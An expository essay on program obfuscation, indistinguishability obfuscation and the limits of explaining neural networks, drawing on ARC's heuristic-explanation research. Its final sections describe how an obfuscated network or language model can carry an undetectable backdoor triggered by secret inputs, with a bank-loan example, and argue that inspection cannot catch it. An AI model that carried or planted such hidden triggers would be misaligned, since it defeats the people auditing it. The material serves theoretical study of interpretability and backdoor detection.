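# Program obfuscation and the limits of explaining neural networks

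## What it means to explain a neural network

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it behaves exactly as before but its code no longer reveals how it works. Cryptographers study its strongest forms, including indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which carries a mathematical guarantee about what the rewritten code hides. A neural network is also a program, but nobody writes it line by line. Instead, an automatic procedure called training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well on examples. The people who ran the training can read every weight and still not know why the network works. The field of interpretability tries to find out why. Cryptography gives reason to doubt that it can always succeed. Neural networks can compute anything that circuits of logic gates can, so if some circuits resist every feasible attempt to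 explain them, some networks should too.

How much this argument proves depends on what counts as an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, has spent several years trying to define "explanation" mathematically.

### Networks as circuits

A neuron with three inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If training gives it the weights 1.98, 1.03 and 0.96 and a threshold of 2.9, rounding these to 2, 1, 1 and 3 doesn't change its output on any of the eight possible inputs. The rounded version is easy to read. When the first input is 0, the total is at most 2, so the output is 0. When the first input is 1, the total reaches 3 if at least one of the others is 1. The neuron therefore computes "first AND (second OR third)", which takes two logic gates.

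A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines it as a list of nodes, each of which either copies an input bit or applies an operation such as AND, OR or XOR ("exactly one of the two") to two earlier nodes. The last node gives the output.

The translation works for whole networks. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and binary multiplication, addition and comparison can all be built from logic gates, so one can replace every neuron with a block of gates and connect the blocks the way the network connects its neurons. Rounding as coarsely as in the example would wreck a large network, but rounding to the precision at which the hardware already runs it changes nothing. More generally, any algorithm that runs in polynomial time can be converted into circuits of polynomial size, as *Two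 combinatorial MA-complete problems* (2020) recalls. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and this is what computer scientists usually mean by an efficient algorithm. Interpretability researchers often use "circuit" to mean a subgraph of a network that accounts for some behaviour, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), but here it always means a circuit of logic gates.

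Logical formulas can also be converted into networks. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) turns any formula written as a list of clauses into a network with one neuron for each clause and one more to combine them. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) does something similar with only three neurons in each layer. Its network takes an encoded assignment of true or false to the formula's variables and outputs the number of clauses that the assignment violates. The formula has a solution exactly when some assignment makes the output zero, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for deciding whether one does. So even for very narrow networks, questions about what a network does across all its inputs are, in the worst case, as hard as the hard problems of logic.

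### The coincidence in a trained network

A network's loss measures its errors, so lower is better. A trained network has far lower loss than one with random weights, and in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC takes this gap as what needs explaining. Training explains how the network got its weights, but ARC wants to know what about these particular weights produces good answers.

ARC expects such an account to exist because of the no-coincidence principle, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers put forward in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023). According to this principle, whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Gowers's example is the digits of π. Mathematicians believe that π is normal, meaning that each digit turns up a tenth of the time, each pair of digits a hundredth of the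 time, and so on, as if the digits were random. Nobody has come close to proving this, and nobody can even rule out that every digit is a 0 or a 1 from some point on. Gowers is confident that π is normal because he thinks a bias in the digits would need a reason, and nearly all the reasons he can imagine would have produced a noticeable bias within the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits, and no bias has appeared.

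He also gives an example where the coincidence is real. The number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Nothing in the expression suggests this, but number theory explains it by showing that the number is the sum of 640320³, 744 and a tiny remainder.

The principle is a generalisation from mathematical experience, and Gowers restricts it to sufficiently natural statements, which for him are roughly those without arbitrary constants. A claim about a trained network involves billions of arbitrary constants, so extending the principle to networks is a substantial further step, and the digits of π support that step less than one might think. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, calls the principle dubious even for mathematics, though "at least somewhat plausibly true". ARC has since recast the principle as a formal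 conjecture about circuits, partly so that someone could disprove it.

The same critic also objects that when GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in American history and the text that records it, so studying the weights won't reveal it. In a 2026 reply under the post, ARC drew a sharper boundary than it had before. ARC said that everything purely computational should have an explanation, while facts about the data enter the explanation as facts, learned from examples. That boundary seems right, though ARC concedes that separating computation from facts about the data in a real network still takes work.

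### Explanations that a machine can check

An explanation, in ARC's sense, is a string of symbols that identifies the structure responsible for a behaviour and that an algorithm can use. A verifier is an efficient algorithm that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and accepts or rejects. Computer scientists call any extra string given to an algorithm in this way "advice", so an explanation is one kind of advice.

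*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives a working example for small networks trained on a kind of abstract arithmetic. Its verifier (in a slightly wider sense of the word) takes the weights and a string encoding the researchers' interpretation of them, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A trivial verifier could always return zero, which is a valid bound for any network but useless. Another could run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation and provides no insight. An interpretation is useful to the extent that it gives a tighter bound with less computation. The bound must hold whatever string the verifier receives, since otherwise researchers could just supply the accuracy as the "explanation".

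The explanation does not have to be readable by a person. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, it may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network. ARC does not think it is safe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats requiring a human-readable explanation as significantly more demanding than requiring any explanation at all.

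The explanation is meant as input to an algorithm that estimates, for instance, how often a network would do something catastrophic. Suppose catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each with probability one in a million, and the explanation shows that they are independent. The algorithm can then multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the network on random inputs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take roughly three million.

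ARC asks for less than most interpretability researchers do in one respect, since a machine must be able to use the explanation but a person need not be able to read it. This makes an impossibility result more damaging, because a network with no explanation that a machine could use also has no checkable explanation that a person could read.

### Why a proof is too much to ask

The accuracy guarantee in the arithmetic example is a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the same approach won't work for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction needs a worst-case bound, and the bounds add up until the guarantee is too loose to be useful. It is also very hard to prove that structure is absent, as the case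 of π shows.

ARC instead proposes heuristic explanations, which make a best guess by assuming there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A random number below N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Without knowing how the primality of x and x + 2 are related, we can treat them as independent and estimate that both are prime with probability 1/(ln N)². The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Once someone notices this, the estimate drops to zero for every pair except 2 and 3. For x and x + 2, accounting for small divisors raises the estimate by only about 30 per cent.

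Unlike a correct proof, which stays correct whatever anyone discovers later, a heuristic explanation is open to revision if someone finds further structure.

The same thing happens inside circuits. Christiano and colleagues estimate how often a small circuit with three inputs outputs 1 by treating the two inputs of every gate as independent. Their estimate is 30/64, but the true frequency is 2/8, because two of the gates share an input and so their outputs tend to match.

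ARC has also proposed a way to score heuristic explanations, called surprise accounting, which adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that looks random but outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, takes one bit and reduces the total to about 107. A fuller explanation shows, gate by gate, that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Since anything OR its negation is true, no surprise remains, and the total is the 23 bits needed to state the explanation. The best explanation in this example is also a proof, but ARC does not expect that in general.

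Because of this flexibility, a heuristic argument can be valid and still mislead. Christiano and colleagues point out that a true observation will sometimes move an estimate away from the right answer by bad luck, and that a person who selects observations to deceive will usually succeed. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all their requirements for handling such arguments sensibly.

### Existence, checking and finding

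Calling a network explainable can mean several things. Existence, the weakest, means that there is some string of reasonable length that the verifier would accept. Efficient checking means that the verifier can decide in polynomial time whether to accept a given string. Efficient finding means that another algorithm, the finder, can efficiently produce an acceptable string from the finished network alone.

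Factoring shows that an answer can exist and be easy to check but still be hard to find. Gowers asks his readers to find the two prime numbers whose product is 35873023. Anyone who has the factors can check them by long multiplication, but finding them is harder, and for numbers of more than a few hundred digits the known methods become impractical. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function, a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

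Cryptographers use computational indistinguishability to define what it means for something to look random without being random. Two sources of strings are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm, given a string from one of them, can determine which it came from with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the strings' length as they get longer. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a random one.

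A pseudorandom generator shows that a reason can exist and be easy to check but hard to find. Suppose the generator stretches 100 bits into 200. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, so it can produce at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of all 200-bit strings, and it is an outrageous coincidence for a given string to be among them. The reason for the coincidence is the seed, and anyone who has the seed can confirm it by running the generator once. But no efficient algorithm can recover seeds from the generator's outputs. If one could, it would also distinguish those outputs from random strings, because we could run it on a string and check whether the seed it returns produces that string. By definition, no efficient algorithm can make that distinction. The example is consistent with Gowers's principle, which requires that the coincidence have a reason but not that anyone be able to find it.

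*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the organisation's returning executive director, separates two claims. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon in the first place at "less than 50-50". A verifier would help by making the hunt for an explanation a well-defined search, though that search could still be hopeless.

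A pseudorandom generator hides its seed in a string that computes nothing. Indistinguishability obfuscation does something similar to the workings of a whole program, which could be a neural network. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that the standard ways of analysing a finished network would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had deliberately obfuscated its weights. This raises the questions of what boundary conjectures about explaining networks use to exclude such cases, and whether ordinary training could produce a network on the wrong side of that boundary even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

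## What program obfuscation guarantees

An obfuscator is an algorithm that takes a circuit and returns another circuit with the same output on every input. The new circuit may be larger, but only polynomially. Definitions differ on what the new circuit must hide. No obfuscator can meet the strongest requirement for all circuits. Cryptographers can achieve a weaker requirement, called indistinguishability obfuscation, under certain assumptions.

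### Code that reveals only its behaviour

When Diffie and Hellman introduced public-key cryptography in 1976, they had no working example. One suggestion was to take a program that encrypts messages with a secret key and compile it into machine code so confusing that nobody could extract the key. Anyone could then encrypt with the program, but only the owner of the key could decrypt.

For this to be safe, the code should reveal nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, call this the virtual black-box property. Take any efficient algorithm A that reads the obfuscated code O(C) and answers a yes-or-no question. There must be another efficient algorithm S, the simulator, that answers yes with almost the same probability without seeing the code. S knows only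 the size of C, and can choose inputs and look at the outputs. In symbols,

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(|C|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|C|),

where S^C means that S can run C but not read it, |C| is the size of C, and ε is negligible. The restriction to yes-or-no questions keeps the requirement weak. If A could give longer outputs, it could just print the obfuscated program, and no simulator could match that for a function too complicated to learn from examples.

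No obfuscator can meet even this weak requirement for every circuit. Barak and colleagues proved this using the fact that one can give a program's code to another program as input, which one can't do with a black box.

Let α and β be two random strings of k bits each. Program C outputs β on the input α and a string of zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only run C and D will almost never see anything but zeros, because getting β out of C requires guessing α, and getting a 1 out of D requires supplying a program that turns α into β. But someone who has the code of both can feed C to D and get a 1. Obfuscating C makes no difference, because D only runs it. If Z is a program that always outputs zeros, feeding Z to D gives 0 (unless β happens to be all zeros). So anyone with the code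 can distinguish C from Z, while nobody with only black-box access can.

One can merge C and D into a single program by adding an input bit that selects between them. If the programs are circuits, however, their input length is fixed, and the obfuscated C may be too long to give to D as input. Barak and colleagues therefore use a different D, which outputs the bits of α in encrypted form and, on request, applies a logic gate to two encrypted bits and returns the encrypted result. Anyone who has the code of C can then run it gate by gate on the input α without seeing α. If the final result decrypts to β, D outputs α. The encryption requires one-way functions, but the proof doesn't need to assume them separately, because they must exist if an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator does.

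A refinement of the construction produces functions that nobody can obfuscate at all, because any program that computes one of them can be used to reconstruct the original code efficiently. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that these functions are contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating other functions. Under strong assumptions, cryptographers have obfuscated password checkers, which output 1 on one secret input and 0 on all others. But considering only simple circuits doesn't help much. If factoring a certain kind of integer is hard, the counterexample can be built as a threshold circuit of constant depth, which is a shallow network of the neurons described earlier, and no rewriting of that particular network's weights could hide how it works.

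### Comparing two circuits

Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out. An obfuscator O satisfies it if, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size and compute the same function, O(C₁) and O(C₂) are computationally indistinguishable. That is, for every efficient algorithm A,

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ ε(|C₁|).

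The probabilities include O's own random choices, so the same circuit can come out differently each time.

The definition compares two circuits and guarantees nothing about either one alone. The neuron from the first section computes "first AND (second OR third)", which takes two gates. "(First AND second) OR (first AND third)" gives the same outputs with three gates. If we add a useless gate to the first circuit so that the sizes match, iO guarantees that nobody can efficiently determine which of the two went into the obfuscator. Anyone can still learn the function by trying all eight inputs. An obfuscator could even turn both circuits into the plain two-gate version and satisfy the definition. iO hides which mechanism the original circuit used, where a mechanism is the way a program arrives at its output.

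If running time doesn't matter, iO is easy. Barak and colleagues list all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and output the first one that computes the same function as the original. Equivalent circuits of equal size lead to the same output, so the output doesn't reveal which of them was obfuscated. But this search takes exponential time, and the output may be a simple circuit that reveals a lot.

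For some restricted kinds of program, an efficient obfuscator can replace each program with the smallest equivalent one. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, consider ordered decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test the input bits in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, which can be computed efficiently from any other diagram for that function. An algorithm that reduces each diagram to its smallest form is therefore a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator. However, if the diagram is a password checker, anyone can read the password off the reduced version.

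Watermarking better illustrates what iO does achieve. Suppose a company marks its program by changing the code without changing any output, and keeps a secret test for the mark. Anyone with an indistinguishability obfuscator can remove the mark by obfuscating the program. An unmarked version padded to the same size behaves identically, so the test can't distinguish the two after obfuscation. Barak and colleagues conclude that iO and even a very weak form of such watermarking can't both exist.

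The definition gives no direct guarantee for two circuits that differ on even one input. Barak and colleagues also defined a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, under which anyone who could distinguish the obfuscated versions of two such circuits could also find an input on which their outputs differ. Ordinary iO, combined with one-way functions, can also hide some differences in behaviour, including a rare exception at a secret input.

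### The best possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum gave a more intuitive description of what iO provides. They call an obfuscator best-possible if its output leaks no more than any other program of similar size for the same function. Formally, for every efficient learner L that extracts information from an obfuscated circuit O(C₁), there must be an efficient simulator S that, given any circuit C₂ with the same size and function as C₁, produces an output S(C₂) indistinguishable from L(O(C₁)).

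Every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O is also a best-possible obfuscator. Given C₂, the simulator obfuscates it with O and runs L on the result. Since O(C₁) and O(C₂) are indistinguishable, so are L's outputs on them. The proof requires O to be efficient because the simulator runs it. Conversely, every best-possible obfuscator is an indistinguishability obfuscator.

Suppose it is possible to write a version of an encryption program from which nobody can extract the key. Then padding the ordinary version with useless gates to the same size and applying iO also hides the key. Anyone who could extract the key from the result could also extract it from the secure version by obfuscating that version first. Nobody needs to know how the secure version works, or even whether anyone has written it.

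iO cannot hide information that every program of similar size for the same function reveals, as happens with the unobfuscatable functions of Barak and colleagues. Whether iO hides anything worth hiding in a network therefore depends on whether some equivalent network of similar size could hide it.

### If P equals NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of those whose "yes" answers an efficient algorithm can check when given a suitable string. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

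Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that if P = NP, efficient iO exists for all circuits. An efficient algorithm could find the smallest circuit equivalent to any given one, breaking ties alphabetically, and that circuit would be a perfect obfuscation under the definition. But there would be no one-way functions and hardly any cryptography. Whenever a short explanation existed that an efficient verifier would accept, an efficient algorithm could also find one. So the existence of iO can't by itself show that some networks resist explanation. The argument also needs one-way functions, or some other assumption that rules out P = NP.

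This extra assumption is fairly mild. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) reviews a simple construction of one-way functions from iO, which works at least if the obfuscator never makes mistakes. Let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0, and let f(r) be the result of obfuscating Z with the random choices r. Anyone who could invert f could test whether another circuit C of the same size ever outputs 1, by obfuscating C and using the inverter to look for choices r that turn Z into the same result. If C always outputs 0, its obfuscations are hard to distinguish from Z's, so the inverter will usually succeed. If C outputs 1 on any input, no such r exists. Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in NP. Roughly speaking, iO therefore gives one-way functions unless randomised algorithms can solve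 every problem in NP efficiently.

The hiding also works only against efficient algorithms. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that if an efficient obfuscator could make equivalent circuits nearly indistinguishable to an opponent with unlimited time, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, and most complexity theorists expect it not to collapse.

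### Constructions and their assumptions

For more than a decade after 2001, nobody had a plausible way to build iO for general circuits. Garg and co-authors proposed the first candidate in 2013. Others followed, but some of the proposals did not work, as Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022) note in *Spoofing Generalization*. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) proved in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* that iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if four problems are hard.

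Two of the four assumptions concern noisy linear equations. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations modulo a prime, each of which is off by a small amount. In the version of learning parity with noise (LPN) used here, most equations are exactly right, but an unknown small fraction are wrong by arbitrary amounts. The third assumption is that there is a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to n^(1+τ), for some τ above zero, even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. The fourth, SXDH, concerns bilinear maps, which combine elements of two algebraic groups and which cryptographers usually build from elliptic curves. All four assumptions must hold even against opponents with somewhat more than polynomial time.

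Cryptographers had studied these problems for years before anyone used them for iO, which makes the result more credible than the earlier candidates. But nobody has proved any of the assumptions, and a large quantum computer would break SXDH, the one about bilinear maps. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) reports that no construction from well-founded assumptions is known to withstand quantum attacks. Breaking SXDH would leave the 2020 construction without its security proof, but would not necessarily provide a way to undo the obfuscation.

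Several candidates aim to resist quantum computers, mostly by relying on lattice problems such as LWE. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists three from 2020–2021 and one from 2025, which uses a new assumption called Equivocal LWE. Hsieh et al. (2025) presented another lattice-based construction at CRYPTO. A different approach makes many small local changes to a circuit without changing its behaviour. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) adapts this approach to quantum circuits but does not give a full construction. The newer assumptions have had much less scrutiny than LWE, and given how earlier candidates fared, some may well fail.

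*How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to obfuscate programs that accept inputs of any length. The construction combines circuit iO, which need only be secure against polynomial-time opponents, with other standard assumptions. Earlier constructions needed a stronger form of security. The new construction's guarantee covers pairs of programs whose equivalence can be proved in a particular weak system of arithmetic.

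None of this is close to practical use. *Idea* (2015) benchmarked the 2013 candidate and found it "far away from being practical". In a comment under Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), the cryptographer Chris Peikert was fairly optimistic. He said that homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, had become many orders of magnitude faster in its first decade, and he expected something similar for obfuscation.

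There has been progress of that kind, from a very low starting point. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced repeated encryption with matrix products in the step that turns functional encryption (in which a key reveals one chosen function of an encrypted message) into iO. They estimate that this makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. The step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated time to run an obfuscated program, and decryption in the underlying scheme takes up nearly all the rest. In the June 2026 revision, their abstract still begins with the statement that iO "remains far from practical". PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap for a practical implementation, has a 2026 target of "≥64-bit obfuscation" and lists the project as 10 per cent complete.

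This computational overhead affects whether anyone could deliberately obfuscate a large network today, and nobody can yet do so with a proof of security. It matters less for the theoretical argument, which only requires an obfuscator that runs in polynomial time, however large the polynomial.

### Obfuscated networks, scrambled code and encrypted weights

One could obfuscate a neural network by writing it as a circuit at the precision of its hardware, applying iO, and turning the obfuscated circuit's gates back into neurons. A neuron with two weights of 1 computes AND if its threshold is 2 and OR if its threshold is 1. A neuron with a single weight of −1 and a threshold of 0 computes NOT. The resulting network behaves exactly like the original and is at most polynomially larger.

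The guarantee covers only networks that give the same output on every possible input, including images of pure noise. Two networks trained separately will almost certainly disagree on some input, even if their test scores are identical, so the definition of iO does not directly apply to them. It also does not apply to a network that was trained but never obfuscated, even if nobody has managed to explain it. Such a network may be as hard to understand as an obfuscated one, but no theorem guarantees that it is.

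Moitra and colleagues show that obfuscation could hide whether a model works on new data. They consider a malicious developer who releases a model that labels all its training data correctly. The model is equally likely to be perfect on new data or no better than a coin flip. Assuming iO and a certain kind of digital signature, no efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart with accuracy above two-thirds, even given the model's code and the training data. Reading the weights is therefore no general substitute for testing. The result depends on new valid inputs being hard to generate, since with plenty of fresh data one could measure the accuracy directly.

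Commercial software often uses a different kind of obfuscation. A common technique, virtualisation, translates a program into an invented instruction set and packages it with an interpreter for those instructions. Goldwasser and Rothblum observe that programmers use many such techniques without any provable security. Nappa's working paper *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes the information this scrambling destroys from the information it only spreads out. Variable names, data types and the programmer's intentions may be permanently lost, but the structure needed to reproduce the program's behaviour has to remain, or the program wouldn't run. Existing tools recover parts of this structure by monitoring the program as it runs in an emulator, or by searching for a small program that matches samples of its inputs and outputs.

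Like a commercial scrambler, iO preserves the structure needed to reproduce the program's behaviour, so the presence of that structure alone doesn't make it recoverable. An attacker would have to refute at least one of the 2020 construction's four assumptions to break its guarantee, but may only need a better tool to break a commercial scrambler.

Obfuscating a network differs from encrypting its weights. A company that encrypts the weights file has to decrypt it before running the network in the ordinary way, and anyone with the key can then study the weights. Homomorphic encryption lets the network run while its weights stay encrypted, but the output is encrypted too, and reading it requires the key. Anyone can run an obfuscated network, read its outputs and inspect every weight without a key, but may still be unable to work out how it arrives at its answers.

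## Why obfuscated programs defeat a search for explanations

iO gives no direct guarantee for two programs that differ on even one input, such as a program with one rare fault and the same program without it. A pseudorandom generator closes this gap. It lets anyone build a circuit that outputs 1 on almost every input and 0 on a secret one, and obfuscate it so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an obfuscated circuit that always outputs 1.

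### Hiding a single exception

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits into 2n. For any 2n-bit string y, consider the circuit that takes an n-bit input x and outputs 0 if G(x) = y and 1 otherwise. The circuit computes G(x), compares each output bit with the matching bit of y using an XOR gate, and combines the results with OR gates. Its size is the same for every y. Let K be a circuit that always outputs 1, padded with useless gates to that size.

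Suppose first that we pick y at random from all 2²ⁿ strings, and call the resulting circuit R. The generator has only 2ⁿ seeds, so it can produce at most 2ⁿ strings, and y is one of them with probability at most 2ⁿ/2²ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ. If y is not one of them, no input x satisfies G(x) = y, so R always outputs 1, just as K does. An indistinguishability obfuscator O then makes O(R) and O(K) computationally indistinguishable. The tiny chance that R and K differ does not affect this result. The definition in *Unclonable Cryptography with Unbounded Collusions and Impossibility of Hyperefficient Shadow Tomography* (2023) explicitly allows for it by covering any two equal-sized circuits from an efficient procedure that produces equivalent pairs except with negligible probability.

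Now pick a random seed s instead, set y = G(s), and call the circuit E. It outputs 0 on the input s. (It also outputs 0 on any other seed that happens to give the same y, but such seeds are a negligible share of all inputs. Otherwise one could recognise the generator's outputs by trying a few random seeds.) Anyone who could distinguish O(E) from O(R) could break the generator. Given a string y of unknown origin, they would build the circuit for y, obfuscate it and examine the result. Every step of that test is efficient, because O is, so the test can't work. We therefore have

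O(K) ≈ O(R) ≈ O(E),

where ≈ means computationally indistinguishable. The attacker's possible advantages at each step add up, so for every efficient algorithm A,

|Pr[A(O(K)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(E)) = 1]| ≤ ε₁ + 2⁻ⁿ + ε₂,

where ε₁ is A's advantage against the obfuscator and ε₂ its advantage against the generator. All three terms are negligible.

Cryptographers call this kind of chain a hybrid argument. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) uses a related chain to show that some exceptions go undetected even by an algorithm that is given the exceptional input.

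With n = 128, the generator has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, and there are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible strings y. The probability that a random y is an output of the generator is at most 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If y comes from a seed, an inspector who ran the circuit on a trillion inputs a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every input, nearly a billion times the age of the universe. These figures cover only brute force. "Negligible" describes what happens as n grows, so the argument alone gives no guarantee for n = 128. How safe the exception is depends on the best attacks on the particular generator and obfuscator.

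### Finders and verifiers

Suppose we have a finder and a verifier for explanations of why a circuit always outputs 1. Running the finder on a circuit, and then the verifier on the circuit and the finder's explanation, is itself an efficient algorithm that accepts or rejects, so it must accept O(K) and O(E) almost equally often. If it accepts the harmless O(K) every time, it also accepts nearly every O(E), even though those circuits have an exception, and if it rejects 90 per cent of the circuits with an exception, it also rejects about 90 per cent of the harmless ones.

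More generally, let p be the probability that the pair accepts O(K). The pair wrongly rejects O(K) with probability 1 − p and wrongly accepts O(E) with probability at least p minus a negligible amount. The two error rates add up to practically 1 or more, which is no better than flipping a coin. So no efficient finder and verifier can both accept every circuit that always outputs 1 and reject every circuit with an exception.

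If no string can make the verifier accept a circuit with an exception, then only the finder fails. The pair never accepts O(E), so it accepts O(K) with only negligible probability, even though K always outputs 1.

This argument applies to any explanation that an efficient algorithm can produce and check, whether it is a list of important neurons, a formal proof or a paragraph of English. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* anticipates this, saying that obstacles to ARC's search for explanations are likely to be obstacles to interpretability research too.

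### How much of the barrier comes from obfuscation

Proving impossibility alone requires neither iO nor a generator. Deciding whether two logic circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete, as Jordan (2013) recalls in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*. Problems in coNP are those whose "no" answers are easy to check given a suitable string, here an input on which the circuits differ. Two circuits with one output bit are equivalent exactly when the circuit that outputs 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise is constant at 1. A deterministic finder and verifier that were right about every circuit would therefore solve the equivalence problem efficiently, and P would equal NP.

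That argument shows only that every such pair fails on some circuit, and it gives no practical way to produce such a circuit. The generator provides a way, even without obfuscation. An inspector can read y from the unobfuscated circuit but still has no efficient way to determine whether any seed produces y.

But the inspector can also see that the program compares something with a fixed string, and can refuse to trust any program that does so. Obfuscation removes this option, because any feature of O(E) that an efficient inspector finds suspicious is just as common in O(K), the obfuscated version of a circuit that always outputs 1.

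Obfuscation can also hide the exception inside any program P. We reserve n bits of the input and change P to give a different output whenever the generator G maps those bits to y. If y is random, the change almost certainly has no effect. If y = G(s), anyone who knows s can put it in the reserved bits and trigger the change. By the same argument, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the obfuscated program with the trigger from an obfuscated, suitably padded P.

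iO does not, however, hide the fact that someone has obfuscated the program. An inspector could adopt the policy of rejecting all code that looks obfuscated. This would catch E and also reject K, which may be a perfectly acceptable price when honest developers have no reason to obfuscate anything.

### Exceptions in neural networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues prove a closely related result for networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They obfuscate a network as described earlier, by converting it to a circuit, obfuscating the circuit and converting the result back to a network. They consider developers who train a model by any method, obfuscate it and release it. If iO and one-way functions exist, a dishonest developer can add a backdoor, which is a secret way to change the model's answer by slightly altering its input.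 No efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even given the full architecture and every weight.

In one example, a bank hires a consultancy to build a model for deciding loan applications. The bank tests the model thoroughly on past applications and finds it accurate. But the consultancy has put a backdoor in the model, and it sells a "guaranteed approval" service that tells customers which small changes to make to their stated salary or address. Even someone who collects many applications in both their original and altered forms can't work out how to alter a new one.

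This result is in some ways stronger than the argument about K and E. E misbehaves on one secret input, whereas the consultancy can turn almost any application into one that the model approves. The result also extends to language models if we assume there is a suitable method for hiding messages in ordinary text.

The theorem compares two obfuscated networks, one honestly trained and one with a backdoor, so it would not apply to a bank that insisted on an unobfuscated network. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that a developer might obfuscate a network to protect trade secrets and private training data. They think it unlikely that a developer could plant such backdoors undetectably under arbitrary training procedures. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, as expected given how slow iO still is.

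### Two mechanisms with the same behaviour

A hidden exception concerns what a program does. Obfuscation can also hide how it does it, and this second argument needs no generator.

Suppose two circuits multiply 64-bit numbers. One uses long multiplication, and the other uses Karatsuba's method, which splits each number into halves and needs three smaller products instead of four. The circuits always give the same answer. We pad the smaller one until their sizes match, choose between them with a coin flip, and obfuscate the chosen one. As with the two versions of the neuron in the previous section, no efficient algorithm can identify which circuit was chosen noticeably better than by guessing, so no finder can reliably recover the original mechanism from the obfuscated code.

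A finder might instead aim to produce a simple program with the same behaviour, whether or not the programmer had it in mind. Nappa defines deobfuscation roughly this way. The coin flip doesn't rule out this aim, since the same simple program would be a correct answer for both multipliers. But the hidden exception is still an obstacle, because a method that always found the smallest equivalent circuit would return a trivial one for O(K) and a different one for O(E), and so would distinguish them.

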